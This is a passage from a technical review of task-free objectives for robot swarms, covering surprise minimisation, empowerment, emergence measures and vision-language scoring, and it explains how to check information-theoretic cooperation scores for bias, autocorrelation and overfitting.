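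The first reply works for an animal that can't easily change its expectations, but not for these agents. Their predictors start from random weights and evolve along with their behaviour, so they can evolve to predict the dark room. The reply does apply when the designer fixes the predictions, since an agent that must find neighbours ahead and behind can't score well alone.

The agents' influence on each other helps explain how patterns form, but they often use it to make things stop changing. In a packed cluster, for example, each robot's surroundings stay nearly constant and are easy to predict. In *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2019) explain that they chose intermediate densities partly because, at very high or low densities, robots could score highly by turning on the spot and predicting that all or none of the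 neighbouring cells were occupied. In a later paper, they also concede that the approach may not encourage exploration or interesting behaviour, and that the variety of behaviours depends on careful choice of the environment and the robots' sensors and actions.

The physical experiments support the critics more than Kaiser and Hamann. In a realistic simulation of ten small wheeled robots, evolved swarms predicted well (a median of at least 0.88, against at most 0.58 for random controllers), but most either stopped or circled on the spot. Kaiser and Hamann then put four real robots in an arena of 2.2 by 2.9 metres with light wooden cubes they could push, and ran evolution on the robots for about 65 minutes at a time. One of five runs failed because of connection errors. In the other four, the median best accuracy reached 0.91, but three ended with robots driving in circles and one with robots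 driving backwards. The robots had pushed the cubes out of the way early on, which left them little to sense.

The experiments show that the method works outside a simulator and needs no task reward. But a robot circling in its own cleared patch isn't cooperating with the other robots. If its early pushing also cleared space for them, that was probably a by-product.

A possible remedy is an environment where doing nothing leaves agents worse off. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes testing agents with individual task-free rewards in a world with limited resources, where otherwise stable habits become unsustainable. Such a world would also make cooperation easier to measure, because agents that run out of resources can benefit from help. However, survival then works like a task, even though the rewards don't include it.

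### Is a packed cluster cooperating?

In a packed cluster, agents block one another, so every sensor reads "occupied" and every prediction is right. By most standards this helps nobody, because the agents can't move, fetch food or do anything else that another agent could use.

The objective rewards only accurate prediction, and the answer changes if accuracy counts as the benefit. Each agent in the cluster keeps its neighbours' readings steady, and because all the agents run copies of the same controller, selection favours a controller partly for the accuracy it gives the neighbours. By this measure, staying in place could meet the evolutionary definition of cooperation, but the designer would also have built in a cooperative goal by scoring identical agents together.

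Retraining the swarm with a separate controller for each agent, and basing each agent's fitness only on its own predictions, would help show why agents settle into lines. If they still did so, it would be because lines improve their own predictions, and their neighbours' steadier readings would be a by-product. If they no longer did, their neighbours' accuracy had been part of the reason. Kaiser and Hamann used only identical controllers, so their results can't separate these explanations. Random dispersion doesn't need this test, since agents that rarely sense one another have little chance to help each other.

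### Four objectives on one model

Empowerment and surprise reward different things, and researchers usually test them in different environments. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) compares four objectives on the Ising model, a standard model of magnets. The model is a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to match their four neighbours. The coupling strength $J$ sets how strong this tendency is. When $J$ is low, the grid is disordered. Above a critical value of about 0.44, most sites point the same way.

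Chen and Prokopenko treat each site as an agent that either flips or stays and senses its own energy, which depends on how many neighbours it matches. For each value of the coupling $J$, they ran 100 simulations of 20 million steps on a 50 by 50 grid. They then calculated which value would score highest on each objective. The agents did not learn, so the results are predictions of what would happen if evolution adjusted only $J$.

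| Objective | What scores highly | Coupling with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive information | Varied readings that can be predicted from earlier ones | Near zero or near critical, depending on the rule for flipping |
| Empowerment | Actions that change the agent's own readings | Strong |
| Free energy, surprise part only | Readings that fit the state of the whole grid | Strong |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Order gained per unit of work spent changing $J$ | Near critical |

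Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future sensor readings. Unlike Kaiser and Hamann's fitness, it discourages the dark room, where an agent makes its readings predictable by keeping them constant. If a sensor always reads 0 and the agent always predicts 0, the fitness is 1, the maximum, but the predictive information is 0 bits because there is no uncertainty to remove. If the sensor alternates between 0 and 1, the agent can still reach a fitness of 1, and the predictive information is 1 bit.

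If a site has more neighbours pointing one way than the other, flipping reverses the sign of its energy, so it can choose between two readings and has 1 bit of empowerment. If two neighbours point up and two point down, its energy is 0 whether or not it flips, so its empowerment is also 0. When neighbours point at random, this tie happens in 6 of 16 cases, and average empowerment is 0.625 bits. As the sites align, ties disappear and the average approaches 1 bit. Average empowerment is therefore highest in an aligned grid, where hardly any sites flip.

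That conclusion doesn't carry over to robots with bodies. In the Ising model, a site can flip however closely its neighbours agree, so empowerment and predictability both favour strong coupling. In a packed cluster, predictability is perfect but empowerment is zero because the robots can't move. Capdepuy's agents had the most empowerment at middling densities for the same reason. The two objectives should therefore conflict at high density in swarms that can jam, although Chen and Prokopenko believe their model represents a broad class of collective systems.

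Chen and Prokopenko propose that groups organise themselves near the critical point because they gain the most order for the least work there. Their simulations fit this, as do earlier models of moving particles, cities and epidemics. However, the efficiency peak is partly built into the measure, which divides the rate at which disorder falls by the work needed, because disorder falls fastest at the critical point. They also acknowledge that their model is at equilibrium, whereas living groups constantly exchange energy with their surroundings. The order they measure is alignment between neighbouring sites, which benefits a site only in the terms of the objective, so none of the four results identifies cooperation.

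### Training on an emergence criterion

The practical criterion for emergence could also serve as an objective, since it needs no task. It rewards a group signal that predicts its own future better than the separate agents do in total. But a swarm tuned to raise this score can do so in ways that have little to do with useful teamwork.

In the earlier example, ten robots choose between two rooms, and the group signal is the parity of the number in the first room. If nine robots choose at random and the tenth picks whichever room makes that number alternate between odd and even, the signal's current value predicts its next value perfectly. No single robot's position helps predict it at all, so the criterion reaches its maximum of 1 bit. The tenth robot is responding to the others, but nobody benefits.

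Tuning a flock gives a more natural result, but the result depends on the version of the score. Rosas and colleagues varied how strongly ten simulated boids avoided one another, using the flock's centre of mass as the group signal. The score was positive only for intermediate avoidance, so training on it would lead to a flock that is neither rigid nor scattered. But with Sas and colleagues' fullest correction, a rigid circle scored higher than a looser flock, so training on the corrected score could produce a rigid flock instead.

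If a network also learns the group signal, the criterion can rise because the network has found a better signal, even though the agents behave exactly as before. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses a learned signal of this kind, with neurons as the agents, and calculates the criterion after each round of training. The paper notes that the criterion can be negative in systems with many parts but treats a higher value as a higher degree of emergence. Comparing groups of different sizes this way is risky, because ten agents in lockstep score −9 bits and twenty score −19, although the two groups are equally coordinated.

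The evidence that raising emergence would improve behaviour is still indirect. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) trained single reinforcement-learning agents in six environments and found that a related measure of emergence tended to rise with long-term reward, but not short-term reward. Its values early in training also helped predict the final reward. The paper suggests using emergence to intervene in training in future work. The correlation in single agents doesn't show that raising the measure would increase reward, let alone make a group cooperate.

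### Scoring a swarm by how it looks

Since 2024, researchers have also used vision-language models, which relate images to text, to judge simulated swarms. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, render a simulation as images and convert each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained to give matching pictures and captions similar numbers. They then search for simulation rules in three ways:

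- find rules whose images match a written prompt
- find rules whose images keep differing from everything earlier in the same run
- find a set of rules whose images differ from one another as much as possible

One test bed is a set of boids that all use the same small neural network to steer left or right according to their nearest neighbours. The search found flocking patterns that the paper describes as exotic and previously unseen.

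Only the searches without a prompt are task-free, because a prompt is a goal in words that the agents share. Searching for images that keep changing also avoids the dark-room problem, in which agents make their surroundings predictable by staying where nothing happens. A frozen swarm always looks exactly like its own past, so it gets the worst possible score.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback*, use prompts to evolve the rules of a swarm. Their system turns a prompt such as "A flock of blue birds" into starting values for the agents' speed, range of sight, noise, and tendencies to align, gather and keep apart. In each generation, it simulates 16 variations, uses CLIP to score how well their images match the prompt, and shifts the values towards those of the higher-scoring variations. In user studies, the results matched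 people's intentions better than manual tuning did.

More recent systems leave more of the choice to a model. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a person writes the first prompt, and a model that watches a video of the result proposes the next one. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, evolve single soft-bodied creatures by showing a model pictures of two at a time and asking, for instance, which moves more adorably. A model could compare swarms the same way if asked which moves more cooperatively.

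A model's score for how cooperative a swarm looks would be a poor measure of cooperation. A swarm trained to raise that score would have a cooperative goal from the start. If the score were used only as a check after training, it would still be based only on images. Vega and Nowzari's six circling dots would get the same score whether they were robots responding to one another or points fixed to a rotating disc.

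## Checking a score before trusting it

Numerical scores, like image-based ones, fail in some cases. A researcher can find many of these cases by first running the score on small systems whose workings are known. If a score is high for two robots that never interact, or the same for a pair that cooperates and a pair that doesn't, it will mislead in the same way on a real swarm.

### Five pairs of robots with known answers

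Robots A and B choose between a left and a right food patch, round after round. A robot with a patch to itself earns 2 points, and robots that share a patch earn 1 each. Here are five pairs:

- Independent: each robot flips its own coin to choose a patch.
- Light: a lamp comes on over the left or right patch with equal chance, and both robots go to it.
- Copying: A flips a coin, and B goes wherever A goes.
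- Own halves: A always goes left and B always goes right, out of habit.
- Giving: the robots keep to their own halves, and A also hands B some food every round, which costs A 1 point and earns B 2.

Mutual information compares the two robots' choices of patch.

The target for synergy is the pair's total score. The independent robots together earn 4 points if they split up and 2 if they don't, so their choices carry 1 bit of synergy, as in the corridor. In the other four pairs the total never varies, so the synergy is 0.

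To measure the response, an experimenter steers A with coin flips and calculates the mutual information between A's forced choices and B's.

To measure costs and benefits, the experimenter switches off one robot's behaviour, leaves the other robot's rule unchanged and compares the scores. In the giving pair, the experimenter stops one robot's gifts, and in the other pairs, one robot chooses its patch by coin flip instead. For example, when A stops following the light, both robots' average scores rise from 1 to 1.5, so following it lowers each robot's score by 0.5.

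| Pair | Mutual information (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Response (bits) | Effect of the behaviour on the robot itself | Effect on its partner | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Synergy is high without interaction |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Mutual information is high without interaction |
| Copying (by B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Mutual information and response are high, but copying does harm |
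| Own halves | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | The partner's gain may be a by-product |
| Giving (by A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 | The first three scores all miss the help |

Synergy is above zero only for the two robots that ignore each other. The robot that gives up food scores 0 on every measure except the cost-benefit test, because it does the same thing in every round and its partner doesn't react.

The cost-benefit test cannot distinguish giving from an accident. If A had a faulty gripper and dropped food beside B every round, the figures would be the same, so the experimenter would still have to retrain A to learn whether the benefit to B matters. The result also depends on what replaces the behaviour. If the experimenter replaced everything A does in the giving pair with coin flips, A's score would rise from 1 to 1.5 and B's would fall from 4 to 1.5. These differences would not measure the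 gift alone, because they also include the benefit of keeping to separate halves.

The response test detects influence only when the experimenter steers the robot that exerts it. Steering B in the copying pair would give 0, because A never looks at B. The experimenter therefore has to steer each robot in turn.

### Short records inflate the score

The figures in the table come from exact probabilities, but a real record is finite. Two robots that flip separate coins for ten rounds will rarely produce the four combinations of left and right in exactly the proportions that independence predicts. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain that such chance differences look like information, so mutual information calculated directly from the counts comes out too high on average. If both agents use the same number of states, $K$, and every combination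 of states occurs, the excess is approximately

$$\frac{(K-1)^2}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. With 25 states, as in Sperati and colleagues' score for wheel movements, and 2,000 samples, it is $576/2{,}773 \approx 0.21$ bits. With 2 states and 10 samples, it is about 0.07.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the general form for agents with $r$ and $s$ states, which replaces $(K-1)^2$ with $(r-1)(s-1)$. It also links the excess for independent variables to the chi-square distribution, which gives the spread of the scores as well as their average. With 25 states and 2,000 samples, independent robots would score about 0.21 bits with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Averaging over many pairs of robots would therefore make a false result look more certain. With 2 states and 10 samples,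 the scores vary much more, and about 1 in 20 independent pairs would score above 0.28 bits.

The excess depends on how finely the researcher sorts the behaviour. Sorting the same 2,000 samples into 5 states instead of 25 reduces it from 0.21 bits to 0.006 bits. Without a correction, robots would seem to coordinate more just because the researcher used more states.

Some scores come out too low when there are few samples. The practical criterion for emergence subtracts one mutual information term for each member of the group, and the estimate of each term is too high. For ten independent agents with two states and ten samples, the first term is too high by about 0.07 bits and the ten subtracted terms by about 0.72 bits in total, so the criterion comes out at about −0.65 bits instead of 0.

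A quick check is to recalculate the score on half the record. Halving the record doubles the bias, so a score that jumps from 0.21 to 0.42 is probably all bias, while a score that stays at 0.21 is probably real. Ince and colleagues describe a refined version that fits a curve to the scores from the full record, its halves and its quarters, then extrapolates the curve to an infinite record.

The formula itself needs plenty of data because it assumes every combination of states occurs many times. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, the bias became negligible at about 32 samples per combination. Two robots with 25 states each have 625 combinations, so by that standard they need 20,000 samples, ten times as many as in the example.

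Ince and colleagues consider a correction essential for comparing the sizes of scores but advise against one for detecting whether any dependence exists, because corrections add noise, which makes real effects harder to find. Bâ's correction avoids this noise by subtracting a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the number of states in use. If a researcher has to estimate that number from the same short record, the correction adds noise again.

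### Agents that repeat themselves

The bias formula also assumes independent samples. A robot that went left a moment ago is usually still going left, so successive entries in its record are partly repeats. This is autocorrelation. When both records have it, there is less evidence than the number of time steps suggests. For a long record, the effective number of samples is about

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{u \geq 1} r_X(u)\,r_Y(u)}$$

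where $r_X(u)$ is the correlation between agent $X$'s behaviour at one moment and its behaviour $u$ steps later.

Suppose two robots never meet and each repeats its last choice 90% of the time. Then $r(u) = 0.8^u$ for both, the sum is 1.78, and 2,000 steps count as only about 440 independent samples. A standard test set to allow 5% false alarms would find a link in about 36% of such pairs.

The formula comes from work on correlation. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) extended it to mutual information and related measures, assuming that relationships are linear and the signals don't drift. In the paper's simulations, standard tests produced false alarms in up to 100% of cases. On brain scans, a test of mutual information had a false-alarm rate of over 80% when it should have been 5%. Filtering out the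 autocorrelation first, the textbook remedy, did not reliably solve the problem.

*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that plain shuffling destroys a record's dependence on its own past, which makes p-values too small. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes a better baseline, which shifts one robot's record in time against another's and so preserves the patterns within each.

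Shifting needs a long record. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that small shifts leave a strongly autocorrelated signal almost unchanged, and that a short recording has too few large ones. For the robots that repeat themselves 90% of the time, the correlation takes about 21 steps to fall below 1%. A record of 100 steps therefore has only about four usable shifts, which can give a p-value no smaller than 0.2. For records this short, pairing robots from separate runs, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did, is a better baseline. It also preserves any training schedule that the two runs share.

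### Comparing one swarm with another

A shuffled or shifted record shows whether a swarm has any dependence. Comparing the synergy of two swarms is harder because their total information may differ.

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025) show why with a simple system in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*. Two correlated sources contribute equally to a target, with random noise added. The sources could be the pushes of two robots, and the target the speed of a box on a slippery floor. The table uses their figures for the sources and their default measure of redundancy, minimum mutual information.

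| | Little noise (variance 1) | More noise (variance 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 2.00 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Redundancy | 0.88 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Synergy | 1.12 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Synergy as a share of the total | 56% | 32% |

The robots push in exactly the same way in both columns. A researcher comparing the swarms would nevertheless conclude that one works mainly through synergy and the other mainly through redundancy. Dividing by the total doesn't help, since synergy grows faster than the total does. Liardi and colleagues compare each system with random ones instead:

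1. Measure the total information in the real system and split it into redundancy, unique information and synergy.
2. Generate a random system of the same kind, and adjust its noise until its total information matches.
3. Split that system's information too, and repeat with many random systems.
4. Report where the real system ranks among the random ones, for example above 90% of them on synergy.

When Liardi and colleagues strengthened the correlation between two sources, redundancy scored this way rose in step with it. Redundancy divided by the total rose slowly until the correlation passed about 0.7, then sharply.

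They also applied the method to brain recordings from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Raw synergy and redundancy both fell under all three drugs because total information fell. When the scores were ranked against those of random systems with the same total information, synergy was higher under the drugs than under placebo and redundancy was lower. Two rival definitions of redundancy also agreed better about each drug after ranking, but they agreed only weakly in a model of all three drugs together.

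Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking means little unless the random systems resemble the real one. A swarm of robots that can jam in a doorway may not resemble any of the linear systems in their main tests. The ranking also doesn't test for interaction, since two robots that never meet can rank high on synergy.

### Features, lag, group signal and scale

A researcher chooses which features of a swarm to record before calculating anything. In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They simulated six behaviours of 30 or 40 moving points that followed fixed rules and had no objective. The behaviours were two kinds of flocking, gathering together, spreading apart and two kinds of random walk. They described each behaviour with four sets of features from earlier research and compared the descriptions using four measures of similarity.

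With one set of features, which includes the swarm's centre and local density, gathering and spreading apart scored 0.86 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The two kinds of flocking scored 0.83, so opposite behaviours scored as more alike than two versions of the same behaviour. With a different similarity measure, the same features clearly separated flocking from gathering. Jesus and Kuckling conclude that the choice of measure affects the scores at least as much as the behaviours do.

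They also trained a classifier to name the behaviour from each set of features. It was right 35% to 49% of the time on new data, compared with about 17% for guessing. That is poor, but each sample covered only half a second, which is not long to tell a gathering swarm from one that is spreading out. Longer samples might improve accuracy.

The score also depends on the time lag. If B copies what A did one step earlier and A flips a coin at every step, their mutual information is 0 at the same moment and 1 bit at a lag of one step. But trying many lags and reporting the best one makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 lags has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The baseline data must therefore go through the same search.

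The choice of group signal can matter just as much. For the ten robots that reshuffle between two rooms, the parity of the number in the first room carries 0.53 bits about its next value. A signal that records whether more than half the robots are in that room carries about 0.002 bits about its next value, so a researcher who tried only this signal would find almost nothing.

The scale of the measurement can hide coordination. If twenty robots drive in ten pairs and each pair picks its own direction, the average heading of the swarm looks random, even though every robot matches its partner's heading exactly.

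Vega and Nowzari go further and argue that whether something is a swarm depends on the observer, because what counts as one thing or many depends on how finely the observer can see and how much of the scene they include. Even with precise definitions, the same group can fit two labels. By Vega and Nowzari's thresholds, their six circling dots are "milling" because they move in a ring, and also "diffusing" because they keep equal distances.

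The argument is convincing for observers who only watch, but an experimenter can also interfere by holding one object still. If the objects are six dots on a disc, they all stop. If they follow separate fixed paths, the others carry on. If they are robots that steer by one another, the others may change course.

Researchers can limit the effect of these choices by fixing them before looking at the results, then repeating the analysis with at least one reasonable alternative for each. If the conclusion changes with the features or the lag, it depends on the analysis as well as the swarm.

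### Judging by a score that training did not raise

Training on a score can also raise it by luck, because the training process keeps any change that increases the score, whatever the reason. Suppose an evolutionary run tests 5,000 candidate pairs of robots, all of which choose left or right by independent coin flips, and scores each pair's mutual information over ten rounds. A pair gets the maximum score of 1 bit if its robots match in every round, or differ in every round, and each robot chooses each side five times. This happens about once in 2,080 pairs, so two or three of the 5,000 should get a perfect score without any coordination. If those pairs are run again for 1,000 new rounds, their scores will fall almost to 0.

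Fresh runs don't help when the behaviour is real but isn't cooperation. In the patch game, a robot that copies its partner and a robot that always takes the other patch both reach the maximum mutual information of 1 bit, but the copying pair earns a total of 2 points per round and the other pair earns 4. Training on mutual information alone gives no reason to prefer the second pair. It would also select against robots that keep to their own halves, which earn 4 points but have zero mutual information.

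Agents can often raise a score more easily by following the same lamp or, for surprise minimisation, packing into a cluster than by cooperating. Cooperation requires two or more agents to learn behaviours that fit together and bring a benefit. A search guided only by the score is therefore likely to find the easier behaviour first, and it may not go beyond it.

The remedy is to judge the trained swarm by a measure that played no part in training and is not closely related to the training score. Cuervo and Alzate's index was too closely related, because it contained the mutual information that their agents were rewarded for raising. For agents trained to depend on one another, a suitable measure is how many points each robot loses when its partner's behaviour is switched off. Agents trained to collect food are expected to collect more of it, so their response to a steered partner is more informative.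 For agents trained to influence others, a good measure is the reward of the agents they influence. If the training score climbs while the separate measure stays flat or falls, the agents have probably learned another way to raise the score.

If a designer tries twenty versions of the training and keeps the one that does best on a second, separate measure, that measure is no longer an independent check. The designer then needs a third measure, or a retraining experiment, that nobody has used to choose between versions.

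### Finding the starting positions where teamwork fails

Even a sound average can hide rare situations in which trained agents get in each other's way. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a method for finding these situations called DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values". A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes a particular action now and the actions it rates highest afterwards. Agents with a shared reward should have roughly equal estimates. If one agent estimates 100 and another estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong.

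DisQ adds up the differences between the agents' highest Q-values at the start of a run:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j}\left|\,Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s)\,\right|$$

Here $s$ is the starting state. The method first measures $D$ in 25 trial runs and sets a threshold that about 10% of starting states should exceed. It then draws new starting states and runs only those whose $D$ is above the threshold. This saves time because the agents can calculate $D$ without playing the run.

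Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four simulated environments, all with a shared reward. They counted a run as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% or so in random testing. They also combined DisQ with a genetic search, which repeatedly alters the starting positions that led to the worst results. The table shows the results for agents that learned separately in one environment, where a "speaker" that cannot move has to guide a "listener" to the right landmark.

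| How the method chose starting states | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| At random, then DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search, then DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

In this environment, DisQ roughly doubled the rate at which testing found failures, with either way of choosing states, and used less than a fifth of the runs. But when three agents sharing one network had to cover three landmarks, random testing with DisQ found failures less often than random testing alone. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, DisQ made no significant difference to the failure rate. Between 63% and 85% of the failures in that game never involved a large disagreement, so DisQ had nothing to detect in those cases.

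A low reward doesn't prove a failure of coordination, since one agent may have played badly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this and checked whether failed runs coincided with events that involve both agents, such as collisions. In the landmark task with two separately trained agents, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed runs and 21.7% of the others. With one shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Coordination problems are therefore more common in failed runs, but the method can't identify which failures are coordination problems.

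DisQ fits poorly with a swarm that has no cooperative goal. A robot that earns only its own reward and starts beside a rich patch should expect more reward than its neighbour, so a large difference between their expected rewards does not indicate a problem. When Gross and colleagues replaced more and more of the shared reward with individual penalties for collisions, the advantage of DisQ shrank, and it had practically vanished once individual penalties made up more than 90% of the reward. A designer of such a swarm could use the genetic search alone, which needs no Q-values, to look for starting positions where the separate measure of cooperation is lowest.
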